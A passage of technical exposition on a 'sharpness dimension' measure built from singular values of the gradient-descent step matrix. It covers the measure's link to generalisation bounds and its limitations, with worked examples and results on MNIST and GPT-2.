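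Their measure uses the one-step matrix I − ηH for a single batch. For each k, sₖ is the logarithm of this matrix's k-th largest singular value, maximized over the attractor and then averaged over the random choice of batches. s₁ describes the largest expansion in any direction, and s₁ + s₂ limits how fast a small area can grow.

Let j be the largest number for which s₁ + … + sⱼ is at least zero. The *sharpness dimension* is then

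D = j + (s₁ + … + sⱼ)/|sⱼ₊₁|.

D is zero if s₁ is negative, and equals the number of parameters if the running sum never becomes negative. For example, if the values are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.2 and all four to −0.3, so j is 3 and D is 3 + 0.2/0.5, or 3.4. Older formulas for the dimension of chaotic attractors combine long-run Lyapunov exponents in the same way.

Tuci and colleagues prove that D is at least as large as a standard fractal dimension of the attractor. This leads to a bound on the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on n training examples, at the worst point of the attractor. The main term is

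2B√(4D log(1/δ)/n),

where B is the largest possible loss and δ is a small distance. Further terms account for δ and for how strongly the attractor depends on the training data. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the main term is smaller than B only if D is below about 800.

The measure takes the largest expansion at each step, so s₁ is an upper limit on the long-run exponent and can be far above it. In the two-step cycle in the double well at η = 1.1, for example, the steps multiply a perturbation by −2.01 and −0.09. The definition gives s₁ = 0.70 and a dimension of 1 for these two points, but the true exponent is −0.86, and a set of two points has dimension 0.

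A positive s₁ also doesn't imply that training is at the edge of stability. The attractor in the theorem must attract whole regions of starting points, so it includes unstable points that almost every run leaves. In the double well at η = 0.1, if we ignore starts so far out that they diverge, the attractor is the interval from −1 to 1. At the crest, one step multiplies a small perturbation by 1.1, so s₁ is about 0.1. But almost every run converges smoothly to one of the two minima, where the curvature is 2, well below the threshold of 20.

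Flat directions cause a further problem. Each direction with no curvature contributes a singular value of exactly 1, so with m such directions, s₁ through s_m are all at least zero and D is at least m. If the small digit classifier used cross-entropy loss, its output layer alone gave it 65 flat directions. Runs can also start anywhere along a flat direction and stay there, so the attractor isn't bounded and the theorem doesn't apply.

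Weight decay restores a bounded attractor in this case, but nearly flat directions can still account for most of D. Suppose one direction expands with s₁ = 0.1 and hundreds of others shrink by only 0.1% per step. About 100 of the shrinking directions cancel the expanding one, so D is about 101.

In practice, Tuci and colleagues estimate D from the Hessian near the end of training, averaged over batches, rather than searching the attractor for its worst point. For a network with 12,960 parameters, which they trained on MNIST with 25 combinations of step size and batch size, D tracked the generalisation gap better than the other measures they tested. D also did well for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, where ordinary sharpness was unreliable.

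The strongest expansion, s₁, is the part of the measure most closely related to chaos, but in the MNIST network s₁ alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. D's success therefore probably depends more on the rest of the spectrum, including how many directions barely shrink. The theorem doesn't directly cover this network, because it assumes a smooth update and a bounded loss. The network's ReLU units have a kink, and its cross-entropy loss has no upper limit.
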